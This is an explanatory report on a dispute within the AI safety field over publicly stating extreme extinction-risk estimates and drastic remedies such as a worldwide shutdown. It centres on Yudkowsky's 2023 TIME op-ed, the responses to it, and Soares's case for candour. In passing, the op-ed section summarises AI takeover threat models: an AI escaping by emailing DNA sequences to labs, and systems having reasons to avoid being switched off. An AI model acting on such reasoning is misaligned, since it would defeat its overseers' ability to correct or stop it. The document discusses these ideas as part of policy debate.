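# The dispute within the AI safety community over stating extreme risk views and drastic remedies in public

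## What the dispute is about and who takes part

AI safety is the field of research and campaigning that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Some people in the field think AI will probably kill everyone if companies keep building it as they do now, and they want governments to halt the work by law. Many of their colleagues think the danger is lower, or doubt that such a halt could work. The field also disagrees about whether the people with the most pessimistic views should state them in full, in newspapers and to politicians, or share only the part that an audience will accept. Researchers who agree on every technical point about AI can still disagree about how much to say in public.

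The safety community is divided among many positions, not just two. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes the wider argument over AI in the same way, as a contest among many voices and ideologies.

### The vocabulary

*Existential risk from AI* means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The fear is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human. It starts from an unsolved problem called alignment, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. In *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, NPR's Martin Kaste asked how a company that built something smarter than people would keep it on their side. Those who expect disaster reason that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue some other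 goal and be clever enough to stop anyone from correcting it. They think it might then kill people because they were in the way, or as a by-product of pursuing its goal.

A person's *p(doom)* is their estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. The term began as insiders' shorthand but spread more widely. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, opened a Senate forum on AI by asking the guests for theirs, according to a strategy statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), whose chief executive attended. The figures are hard to compare because some people count only extinction, while others also count a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything. People also make different assumptions about whether governments will step in.

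The *Overton window* is the range of positions that people can hold in public without serious political harm, and it changes over time. MIRI thought that events such as the release of ChatGPT had shifted it. It pointed to a one-sentence statement from 2023 in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

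People who want to influence AI policy can play an *inside game*, through jobs, advice and private access, or an *outside game*, through public argument, protest and pressure. According to Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the safety field mostly played the inside game for years. Researchers talked to executives and to the policymakers they could reach directly, partly because they feared that public attention would set off a race to build superintelligence. The outside game is newer, and its protests are still small. Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested against the AI race at Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026.

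In this report, a *pause* is a temporary stop to training more powerful AI systems. A *shutdown* is an indefinite, worldwide and enforced stop to developing frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. In a *blunt statement*, a speaker publicly gives their full estimate of the danger, the full remedy they want, or both. In a *cautious statement*, a speaker publicly mentions only the risks or policies they think an audience will accept.

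### The parties

MIRI is a Berkeley nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. By the end of 2020, its leaders judged that their latest research push had largely failed. In 2023 they put policy and public communication ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. If governments will not go that far yet, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to order a halt later. Its leaders thought even this plan was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other they knew of.

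PauseAI is an activist group that organises publicly. Holly Elmore founded its American branch, PauseAI US, which wants a global treaty prohibiting smarter-than-human AI until people know how to make it safe, and federal and state safeguards in the meantime. The branch relies on volunteers who run local groups and press their lawmakers.

ControlAI, a nonprofit that works in Britain and the United States, campaigns for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence. Its staff meet lawmakers in private, as in the inside game, but they talk about extinction "without mincing words", in ControlAI's phrase. More than 110 British lawmakers have joined its coalition, and since mid-2025 it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and congressional staff. ControlAI refuses to back measures that do not address the extinction risk, such as moratoriums on data centres. Connor Leahy, who directs its American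 work, came from Conjecture, a venture-funded alignment research company that Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced in 2022.

Much of the field's money has come from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that began funding AI safety in 2015 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its founding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

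People who work on safety inside the AI companies can influence those companies from within. Some of them write or apply their employer's *responsible scaling policy* (RSP), which states the safety measures the company will take as its models reach set levels of capability. Company employees also speak in public, usually with care. In July 2026, 1,171 of them, from safety teams and elsewhere, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and their statement does not use the word "extinction".

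### The letter of March 2023

The dispute over public statements took its present shape around the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute, a nonprofit that has worked on large-scale technological risks since 2014, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not quickly agree to pause.

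The institute also proposed that labs and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols and submit to outside audits. Developers would meanwhile work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. Other AI research could continue.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the open letter after consulting AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", so in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published at the end of the month, they suggested a limit on the computation used in a training run, which most researchers treat as a fair proxy for a model's power. They conceded that the reforms they wanted would take longer than six months, that some signatories had hedged their support, and that after the letter leaked early, pranksters had added people who never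 signed. The genuine names still included more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors by then, and the total now stands at 31,810.

The letter was fairly restrained. It put no probability on catastrophe, never mentioned extinction, and raised the largest dangers as questions, such as whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Yudkowsky thought a pause was far too little, and before the end of the month he called for a shutdown in a TIME op-ed. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) discussed the letter and the op-ed together, and noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed the letter.

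### Four things that "extreme" can mean

People who call a statement about AI extreme may be objecting to how likely the speaker says catastrophe is, how drastic the proposed remedy is, how certain the speaker sounds, or how the speaker treats colleagues who disagree. People in the dispute often conflate these objections, although an audience might be unbothered by a high estimate of the risk but still be repelled by an insult.

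People who think extinction is more likely don't always call for more drastic remedies. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent may want a shutdown because they think no industry should run such a risk with everybody's lives, while someone who puts it at 80 per cent may ask for very little because they think a shutdown is politically hopeless.

Certainty is how firmly a person holds an estimate, which is also separate from how high the estimate is. A speaker can put the risk at 90 per cent while acknowledging that the figure rests on contested arguments, and another can put it at 2 per cent in a tone that dismisses any higher figure.

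People who agree about the danger can still quarrel over conduct. In one forum thread Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, answered a charge that its leaders had been "quite consistently deceptive" in how they presented existential risk. Miotti listed years of speeches, testimony and op-eds on extinction, and accused Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, of making vague accusations against the group for years. The argument was about honesty between colleagues and did not involve anyone's p(doom).

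An invented example shows how the four can combine. Maria, a policy researcher, tells a parliamentary committee that she puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 60 per cent, but that her estimate could be badly wrong. She would like a shutdown, but she asks the committee only to make companies report serious accidents, because she doubts it will pass anything stronger. She calls the previous witness, who said the danger was remote, a careful scientist and says she hopes he is right. Maria is blunt about the danger but cautious in what she asks for, tentative about her estimate and courteous to someone she disagrees with, so a reporter who called her an extremist could point only to the 60 per cent figure.

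### The two causal claims

A disagreement about cause and effect underlies the arguments about honesty and good manners. Part of this disagreement concerns what scholars of social movements call the *radical flank effect*, in which a movement's radical groups increase or decrease support for its moderate ones.

People who favour blunt statements think they widen the Overton window. They argue that politicians will not propose a shutdown while the idea sounds mad, and that it will keep sounding mad as long as the experts who favour it ask in public for something milder. Once some of them speak plainly, others who share the worry learn that they are not alone, and each supporter makes the next one easier to win. Miotti says the backing of dozens of British lawmakers made it slightly easier for ControlAI to get a hearing in Canada, Germany and the United States. In MIRI's *A case for courage,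 when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares, the institute's president, argues that listeners pick up the speaker's own attitude, so a person who seems ashamed of the belief invites others to treat it as shameful, while one who treats the threat as obvious and serious is more likely to get a serious response. Supporters of bluntness say it also helps moderates, because a licensing law looks modest beside a shutdown.

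People who favour caution argue that blunt statements damage credibility, and that much of the damage falls on others in the field. An official who has met one safety researcher demanding a worldwide halt may expect the same from the next, who may then be refused a meeting or lose a vote on a measure that could have passed. Opponents also quote the most drastic statement they can find and attribute it to the whole field. According to Transformer, the AI policy commentator Anton Leicht considers expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation the field's strongest assets, and fears that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. Forecasts can also turn out to be wrong. A commenter on MIRI's strategy statement worried that if the institute based its whole case on alignment being hard, and researchers then made progress or seemed to, nobody would listen when it gave other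 warnings. Lisa Thiergart, one of MIRI's own staff, disagreed with its turn to public outreach and wanted stronger technical arguments for government scientists, regulators and decision makers at AI companies.

### The setting by late 2026

Both claims date from a time when almost no one in power was discussing a halt. By autumn 2026, that had changed. In July, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives drew up a bill to let the government order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). In September, Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive,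 Dario Amodei, called for slower progress but not a halt to training. Amodei still thinks the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with his call. President Trump disagreed and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

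## The 2023 TIME op-ed and how other safety researchers reacted

Yudkowsky's op-ed appeared in TIME on 29 March 2023, the same day as the pause letter. TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page lists it as *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*. Yudkowsky thought a six-month moratorium would be better than none, and he respected the people who had signed, but he refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little to solve it.

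### What Yudkowsky asked for

The letter had focused on AI that could compete with humans, but Yudkowsky was worried about what would happen once AI became smarter than humans. He argued that nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lie, so a lab might cross one without noticing. If anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, he expected the most likely result to be that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He thought survival was possible in principle, but that it would take precision, preparation and scientific insights that nobody had.

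He argued that six months would not help. AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its present abilities, and he thought making a superhuman system safe could reasonably take at least half that long. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he believed the first serious failure here would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He also said that many AI researchers feared a catastrophe, more than said so publicly, but kept working because they thought others would carry on if they quit. He wanted the rest of humanity to step in and stop them all at once.

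He therefore demanded an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs (the chips companies use to train AI) and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use in a training run, and lower the cap over the years because better algorithms let developers build the same system with less computation. He would have liked to exempt AI trained only on problems in biology, but was ready to drop the exemption if it complicated matters.

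Two sentences on enforcement drew most of the attention. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted allied nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs. Opponents later used the airstrike line against the wider AI safety field.

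The op-ed stated its conclusion and remedy but gave little of the supporting argument. Yudkowsky described one way an AI might escape from computers, by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that he had left out the two standard reasons for expecting an AI to turn on people. One is that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal. The other is that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

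### The addenda of 30 and 31 March

Some readers said Yudkowsky had called for violence. He answered them on Twitter, and the reposted op-ed includes two of his replies as addenda.

In the addendum of 30 March, Yudkowsky argued that politics rests on force and that writers should admit it. He said that people who defy a law go to jail, where guards may shoot them if they try to escape, and that a treaty may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He took from George Orwell the idea that euphemisms let governments win support for brutal policies by hiding the harm they do. He also drew on Robert Heinlein, the science-fiction writer, for the idea that citizens should not feel morally superior to the police and soldiers who defend them. Yudkowsky said he had stated the harm his treaty could do so that honest opponents could argue that it was too great. He thought that people who attacked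 him for this were punishing candour.

Yudkowsky also distinguished lawful from unlawful force. People who say they oppose violence do not usually object to punching an attacking mugger or to collecting taxes. He did not claim that lawful force is always right or unlawful force always wrong. His example was a city councillor who enforces zoning rules that block new housing. Yudkowsky thinks such rules are wrong and knows they are backed by force, but he does not endorse shooting the councillor.

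That is a reply to anyone who took the op-ed as an invitation to attack data centres. It is a weaker defence of a strike on a country that never signed the treaty, because the councillor and the citizen live under the same law, but the non-signatory has not accepted the law the alliance would be enforcing.

In the addendum of 31 March, Yudkowsky came close to conceding this. He agreed with critics that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance declaring its intent to strike a non-signatory would be doing something "extraordinary". He offered one precedent, Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. But he thought a treaty that every country had to join voluntarily was impossible, so such an alliance was the only version that might work. He did not expect governments to adopt it, and wrote that he had spent twenty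 years trying to find other options.

Most of that addendum concerned nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky denied proposing that anyone use them first, and said the taboo against first use still made sense to him. He meant that the allies should be willing to bomb a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. The risk of a nuclear exchange would come from the owner's response.

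Yudkowsky thought a threat to bomb a GPU cluster would be safer if the countries making it did so openly and early. Suppose the United States, Britain and China come to believe that a large Russian cluster could kill everyone. They decide to bomb it whatever Russia threatens, but don't say so. Russia assumes they will back down and finishes the cluster, and the allies bomb it. This starts a war that a clear warning might have prevented. Yudkowsky pointed out that this reasoning would hold even if the allies were wrong about the danger.

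He also thought his meaning would be clear to anyone who had not already heard a false account of it, but some readers on the forums seem to have misunderstood him. Wil Perkins, a critic on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, wrote that Yudkowsky was calling for "literal nuclear strikes". Daniel Eth, defending the op-ed against that charge, said that the force might plausibly include nuclear weapons. Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked where Yudkowsky had said so, and Eth withdrew the remark, citing Yudkowsky's clarification. Eth was a sympathetic and careful reader and still made the same mistake as Perkins, so the op-ed's wording was partly to blame.

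### Praise for stating the whole request

Members of LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded, argued about the op-ed in the thread *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. Many admired it. One commenter liked that Yudkowsky made a huge request of the world and spelled out how huge it had to be. The commenter still planned to sign the pause letter to build momentum, but had seen programmers on another forum suspect the letter was a ploy by companies losing the race. The op-ed was hard to read that way because it called for everyone to stop. Another commenter argued that if Yudkowsky believed nothing milder would work, he and those who agreed with him should advocate exactly what he proposed, without softening it.

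Others valued the op-ed's honesty. One wrote that the field had debated extinction for years while many people and organisations deliberately avoided telling the public. Someone replied with a list of warnings that had already reached politicians, including Barack Obama's 2016 conversation with WIRED about a book on superintelligence.

Two commenters in the thread disagreed about what Yudkowsky was trying to do. One thought he expected to lose and was therefore gambling on a move with a wide range of possible results, as a football team that is a goal down in the last minute sends its goalkeeper forward. This commenter was also annoyed on behalf of other alignment teams, whose work would probably get harder. The other thought that telling people nearly the whole truth about something they care about was the obvious strategy, not a gamble, after years of cleverer strategies had failed.

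Both could be right, because a statement can be honest and also risky. But colleagues might object for the same reason that a football team would not send its goalkeeper forward when the score is level. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent has far more to lose from a failed gamble than one who puts it at 99 per cent.

### Fear of putting people off

The commenters who disliked the op-ed mostly worried about its effect on other people. One EA Forum member expected the plan to fail and the field to lose credibility, which would make it harder to work with people who cared about alignment but wanted to use AI to improve the world. Another worried that if AI kept improving for several years and nothing terrible happened, the public might decide the warnings had been foolish and ignore the next one. A third commenter, Nick Laing, doubted that extreme arguments alienate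 people from a cause and thought they might even help its moderate groups, a claim researchers have tested in other movements.

A LessWrong commenter who had heard the talk inside a leading AI lab said the prevailing view there was that Yudkowsky "came off as an unhinged lunatic", and added that ordinary people do not respond well to calls to drop bombs. This is one anonymous person's impression of one company, but it is a useful check on the praise, which came largely from a site whose members had been reading Yudkowsky for years. Another commenter in the same thread noticed that people who criticised his public relations were getting downvotes.

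Scott Aaronson gave a signed and much friendlier response in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* (2023). A theoretical computer scientist, he was spending the year at OpenAI working on the foundations of AI safety, though he spoke only for himself. He asked people who wanted a pause whether their reasons would have applied to the printing press or the internet, why the pause should last six months, how they would know when it was safe to resume, and whether they had been mocking GPT as unimpressive until the week before.

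Aaronson thought Yudkowsky could answer all four questions. Yudkowsky would say that AI differs from earlier inventions because it could become to humans what humans are to orangutans, and that a six-month pause is far too short but better than nothing. He would let developers resume once they understood their systems well enough to explain mathematically why the systems will do no harm. He would also say that GPT-4 is frightening because it is extremely impressive. Aaronson was more puzzled by signatories of the pause letter who had belittled the technology and then demanded a halt to it.

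Aaronson was not persuaded, though. He has two children and wanted to see them grow up, but he found too many gaps in the story that starts with training a GPT-5 and ends with their deaths. He could just as easily imagine a story in which GPT-5 helps save the world, and did not see why the first story should be a thousand or a million times more likely. He said that one major human tragedy caused by a generative AI model might be enough to make him support a pause. He therefore rejected the op-ed's premises but thought its drastic remedy was consistent with them, and did not dismiss its author as unhinged.

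Some objections concerned accuracy. Yudkowsky had quoted an email from his partner, who was moved by a child's lost tooth and by the speed of AI progress. He presented this kind of grief as "the insider conversation". A LessWrong commenter thought this would mislead TIME's readers, because it described the household of one insider with unusually extreme views. The commenter also said that no existing argument was rigorous enough to support the flat statement that everyone will die.

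TeddyW, an AI developer, objected on the EA Forum to the claim that researchers keep working while believing they are about to kill everyone, and said they had never met anyone like that. Another member had also never met an AI developer who put the chance of doom above 50 per cent, but often talked to people at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind who put it between 0.1 and 10 per cent. That member saw little moral difference between a 5 per cent and a 50 per cent chance of killing everybody.

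### One member's test on four friends

Most of these people were guessing how outsiders would react. One EA Forum member instead sent the op-ed to four friends who did not work on AI, take part in effective altruism or live in the San Francisco Bay Area, then summarized their reactions and checked the summary with them.

The first friend could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but took the experts' worry seriously and wanted to slow development drastically. The second thought safeguards made sense but found the article overwrought and its argument incomplete, because it was unclear why an AI would want anyone's atoms. The third found it hard to argue with someone who knew so much more, and also favoured slowing down. The fourth found the tone a little over the top and remained optimistic about AI, but wanted more safeguards.

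All four friends wanted more caution, and two disliked the tone. The summary doesn't report any of them endorsing airstrikes or an indefinite shutdown. Nobody asked for their views beforehand, so the op-ed may have made them more willing to accept milder measures, or they may have favoured those already. Nobody showed a calmer article to another group for comparison. The friends were also answering someone they knew, and the member described them as smart, reasonable and unrepresentative of TIME's readers. Even with a random sample, four out of four would be weak evidence, because an evenly split public would produce that result one time in sixteen.

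Critics also feared that officials and AI researchers would become less willing to work with the rest of the field. The test could not show whether that was true, because the four friends had no such dealings. Perkins objected to sharing the article with outsiders because it might put them off effective altruism. Someone replied that TIME had a print readership of 1.6 million.

### Was it ordinary treaty enforcement?

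The longest argument on LessWrong began when a commenter said that the airstrike passage was "not in any way a call for violence". The commenter argued that treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons set clear limits, and that firm enforcement makes war less likely. Another person replied that it was absolutely a call for violence, because Yudkowsky wanted to bomb countries that had never joined the proposed AI treaty.

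Defenders replied that people do not normally use the phrase for laws and treaties, even though both are backed by force. They worried that readers would hear "bomb data centres" and miss the international coalition. One defender on the EA Forum expected that if the major powers ever agreed to such a treaty, smaller countries would probably give in to diplomacy or sanctions before anyone resorted to airstrikes.

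The critics had the stronger argument about precedent. One pointed out that countries have rarely used force over breaches of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and that when they did, the legality of using force was highly questionable. Defenders cited Israel's strikes on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, neither of which led to a wider war. But an EA Forum member called Jason noted that in both cases a nuclear power attacked a country without nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky's proposal also covered countries that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

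Supporters were also asked, as a test of their commitment, whether they would back bombing an American data centre if China and Russia accepted the plan and the United States refused. Several LessWrong members said they would, at least once diplomacy had failed. One compared the situation to a country developing an incurable virus while promising that it would only infect terrorists.

Some readers agreed with the op-ed's call for an international ban but not with its wording. A LessWrong writer who shared most of Yudkowsky's concerns would have asked for the same ban but left out the two most quoted sentences. The writer admitted, though, that the op-ed might have won attention because it was bold. According to the LessWrong thread, a Fox News reporter had raised the op-ed's warning at a White House press briefing. Another reader first thought that Yudkowsky should have said only "make it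 illegal", but then reflected that politicians talk openly about prison sentences when they promote a law.

### When a threat of force would be worth making

Commenters also disagreed about how high p(doom) must be before the plan makes sense. An EA Forum member called justsaying said the plan was insane for anyone who put the risk below 20 per cent, and later explained that they were referring to bombing data centres in nuclear-armed countries. Bensinger disagreed, saying that even a 15 per cent risk of extinction should make people far more afraid of AI than of nuclear war. Another member thought that a risk of 10 to 20 per cent could justify a response on roughly the scale Yudkowsky wanted.

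A simple calculation shows how they could reach such different answers. A threat of force is worth making, on this reasoning, if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than it adds in nuclear risk, after adjusting for how bad a nuclear war would be compared with extinction:

p × r > q × h

Here *p* is the probability of extinction from AI without the threat, and *r* is the share of that risk the threat removes. *q* is the added probability of nuclear war, and *h* is the harm of such a war as a fraction of the harm of extinction. The break-even value of *p* is therefore *q* × *h* ÷ *r*.

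These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the threat would remove a quarter of the extinction risk, and a nuclear war would be half as bad as extinction. A critic thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a nuclear-armed country defies the treaty and gets bombed, and a 50 per cent chance that the bombing leads to nuclear war. That adds 20 percentage points of nuclear risk, equivalent to 10 points of extinction risk. If p(doom) is 20 per cent, the threat removes only 5 points of extinction risk, so it does twice as much harm as good. If p(doom) is 99 per cent, it removes almost 25 points and is worth making.

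A supporter agrees with the critic about everything except the chance that a country would defy the threat. The supporter expects most countries to give in, and so puts that chance at 4 per cent. The threat then adds 2 percentage points of nuclear risk, which count as 1 point of extinction risk. At a p(doom) of 10 per cent, the threat removes 2.5 points of extinction risk, so the supporter thinks it is worth making.

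| Illustrative assumptions | Added risk of nuclear war (q) | Harm relative to extinction (h) | Share of AI risk removed (r) | Break-even p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defiance is likely | 20% | 0.5 | 25% | 40% |
| Defiance is rare | 2% | 0.5 | 25% | 4% |
| Defiance is likely, but extinction is far worse because it also prevents future generations | 20% | 0.05 | 25% | 4% |
| Defiance is rare, but the threat barely slows AI | 2% | 0.5 | 2.5% | 40% |

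People can therefore agree or completely disagree about the plan, whether their p(doom) estimates are the same or very different. This soon came up in the exchange between justsaying and Bensinger, when justsaying replied by asking how likely a large nuclear war would be if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, and how much of the risk from AI the strategy would remove. The answers would provide most of *q* and all of *r*.

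*Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy* (titotal, 2023), an EA Forum post, was the most developed criticism and mainly attacked *r*. titotal considered a case in which China ordered the United States to dismantle OpenAI within six months or have its data centres bombed, and put the chance that America would comply below 1 per cent, because giving in would invite more ultimatums. America would be more likely to hide its data centres and speed up its research, with less attention to safety. The threat would then add nuclear risk without reducing AI risk. titotal allowed that the plan might make sense for Yudkowsky, whose p(doom) is near 100 per cent, but this concession does not fit the argument, because if *r* is zero, no value of *p* can justify the threat.

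Yudkowsky's proposal differed slightly from this ultimatum because he wanted a coalition of countries to bind themselves first. titotal replied that a nuclear power that refused to join would face the same ultimatum and react in the same way. Countries willing to form such a coalition would also have better options, such as sanctions, cutting off chip supplies and spending vastly more on alignment research. Those measures would lower p(doom) before anyone had to threaten a strike, so today's value is the wrong one for the calculation.

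A LessWrong commenter pointed out that the calculation also leaves out AI development after a nuclear war. It treats the war as a separate harm, but the survivors might go on to build AI in a world where countries found it harder to cooperate and people associated alignment with the war. That would bring back some of the extinction risk the threat had removed.

Other critics did not accept that such a calculation could settle the matter. titotal imagined Uganda training an AI to find a cure for a disease afflicting its people, and foreign powers bombing the country under a treaty it had never signed. titotal thought this would be wrong even if the powers tried to compensate Uganda in other ways. Another EA Forum member saw the op-ed as a reason to take seriously the movement's warnings against taking drastic action because a quick estimate suggests it would do more good than harm.

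## Whether blunt statements widen what can be discussed

People who argued over the TIME op-ed mostly asked whether Yudkowsky's plan was right and how outsiders would take it. Some of his defenders also hoped the op-ed would make it easier for others to talk about halting AI. This Overton window argument works only if four things happen.

Someone says in public what few people dare to say. Others who privately agree learn that they are not alone. As more of them speak up, agreeing does less damage to each newcomer's reputation. Finally, politicians, who seldom want to be the first to voice an unpopular view, act on it.

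Blunt warnings can fail to widen the discussion in several ways. A warning may get no attention, or listeners may mistake it for something else, such as a company boasting about its product. Even listeners who understand it may learn nothing about what anyone else thinks. Yudkowsky has predicted disaster for so long that a senator would learn little about other people's opinions from another warning by him, but the same words from an employee of an AI company suggest that the employee's colleagues may be worried too. Agreeing can also become riskier if the public starts to associate the view with people it dislikes. And politicians can call AI terrifying and then pass no legislation.

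A small change in one person's willingness to speak can determine whether others follow. In a hypothetical group of six senators who privately fear superintelligence, the first will say so whatever the others do, the second will speak once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on, so all six end up speaking. If the second senator instead waits for two colleagues, the first speaks and nobody follows. An observer would call the first speech a success in one case and a failure in the other, even though the speech and the senators' beliefs are the same in both.

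### Soares's argument for courage

Nate Soares argued for bluntness in a June 2025 essay for MIRI. He claimed that listeners copy a speaker's shame or confidence. He also argued that worried people often talk to officials about a smaller danger because they expect it to be better received, and that they are usually wrong about this. His example was a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing anyone said was that future AIs might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries. They feared that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and thought the process could start within three years.

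Soares also thinks a grave warning tied to a mild request looks suspicious. He asks why people who really believed everyone was going to die would propose a law about annual reports. A listener may decide that they don't believe their own warning, or that they want something else.

One reader replied that climate campaigners can demand an end to most carbon emissions and still support subsidies for solar power. This is normal politics, and few people find it sinister. The comparison is a good answer to the idea that mild requests are suspicious in themselves. Soares's complaint is stronger against people who make a mild request and never mention their larger fear, because their listeners can't make sense of the request.

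Soares uses "courage" to describe the content of a statement, not its tone. He accepts that arrogance and overconfidence annoy people and can cause a backlash. In his view, a speaker can tell a senator that they don't have to agree, and offer to work together on other things, as long as the speaker has plainly named the danger they actually fear. One of his examples of a courageous sentence is "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." He objects when someone who mainly fears superintelligence says only that it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons.

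In the comments on the MIRI essay, a LessWrong member called Buck agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious. He argued that listeners then wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots, and stop raising their real objections. Soares agreed. He had wanted people to stop getting lost in arguments over whether the risk is 25 or 90 per cent, and to start from the plain recklessness of building superintelligence with very little idea of how it works.

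Buck also pointed out that the dinner was evidence about which beliefs go over well, not about how to express them. The official already held the alarming view, so the story isn't an example of bluntness changing anyone's mind. It does support the narrower claim that people who work on AI safety sometimes underestimate how much an official already agrees with them.

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, wanted to go further than Soares and call people who work at AI companies evil. He thought the public would not believe in a threat to their children if the people warning about it refused to condemn those responsible. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected to comparisons with the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in the discussion that followed, and said the thread gave him no motivation to engage with people who held such views. Miller was asking campaigners to treat AI researchers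 differently, whereas a speaker could follow all of Soares's advice about content without insulting anybody.

### Who endorsed the book

Soares's main evidence was the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his September 2025 book with Yudkowsky. Of the seven national security professionals they approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they didn't have time. People with only a slight personal connection to Soares and Yudkowsky also responded well, including former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, geneticist George Church and actor Stephen Fry.

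Other groups were less forthcoming. The authors emailed some celebrities without an introduction, and few replied. Some media personalities said they didn't endorse books, though many invited the authors onto their shows. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, although some officials praised the book in private.

A reader objected that this evidence depends heavily on whom the authors asked and which sentences they printed. Someone on the book's side replied that the endorsements would have been surprising even if they were the best of a very large number, because "you usually just can't find cherries like those". That is a fair answer to anyone who thought no respectable person would praise such a book, but it doesn't help estimate how most respectable people would react. Soares admitted that MIRI's attempt to keep a table of its approaches to possible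 endorsers had "devolved into chaos".

The endorsements also differ in how much the endorser risks. A retired central banker can recommend an alarming book without having to vote on its proposals, and someone can think a book important while rejecting its remedy. The officials who praised the book privately liked at least some of its message but did not say so in public.

### Allies who rejected the book's certainty

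Several people who liked the essay did not believe the claim in the book's title. One said they thought it was false but agreed that people should be honest about their beliefs. Another, who disagrees with Soares on many topics, took his advice to mean that each speaker should find a position they can state without embarrassment. Their own position was that there is a real threat to humanity's survival and that society should do more about it. So a person can accept everything Soares says about candour and still state a much milder view than his.

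Allies also had doubts about the worldwide halt the authors want. A LessWrong member who put the risk at about 25 per cent said they could not honestly announce that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop" without saying how, because a coalition to stop it might make many possible futures much worse. They compared it to Iranian leftists confidently arguing that the Shah's regime had to end, when what mattered was how it ended and what replaced it. Another member replied that people with such doubts often leave outsiders thinking they want AI development to continue, when they would stop it if they knew a safe way. The first member conceded the point and promised to say more often that they wished people wouldn't build these systems.

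Soares overstated how much experts agree. He wrote that hardly anyone who had studied the issues thought the chance of danger was really small, and readers corrected him. One reader cited Quintin Pope, a researcher whose estimate they remembered as about 1 per cent, and another said they had met educated sceptics at or below that level. The Overton window argument assumes that a blunt statement tells listeners what other people believe. A senator who learns that a speaker exaggerated expert agreement has a reason to discount the speaker's next claim.

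### Two lessons from one vetoed bill

SB 1047 was a California bill that, in Soares's summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. While its drafters were writing it, he advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and the need for strong rules to prevent it, but they didn't take his advice. The legislature weakened the bill further and passed it in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

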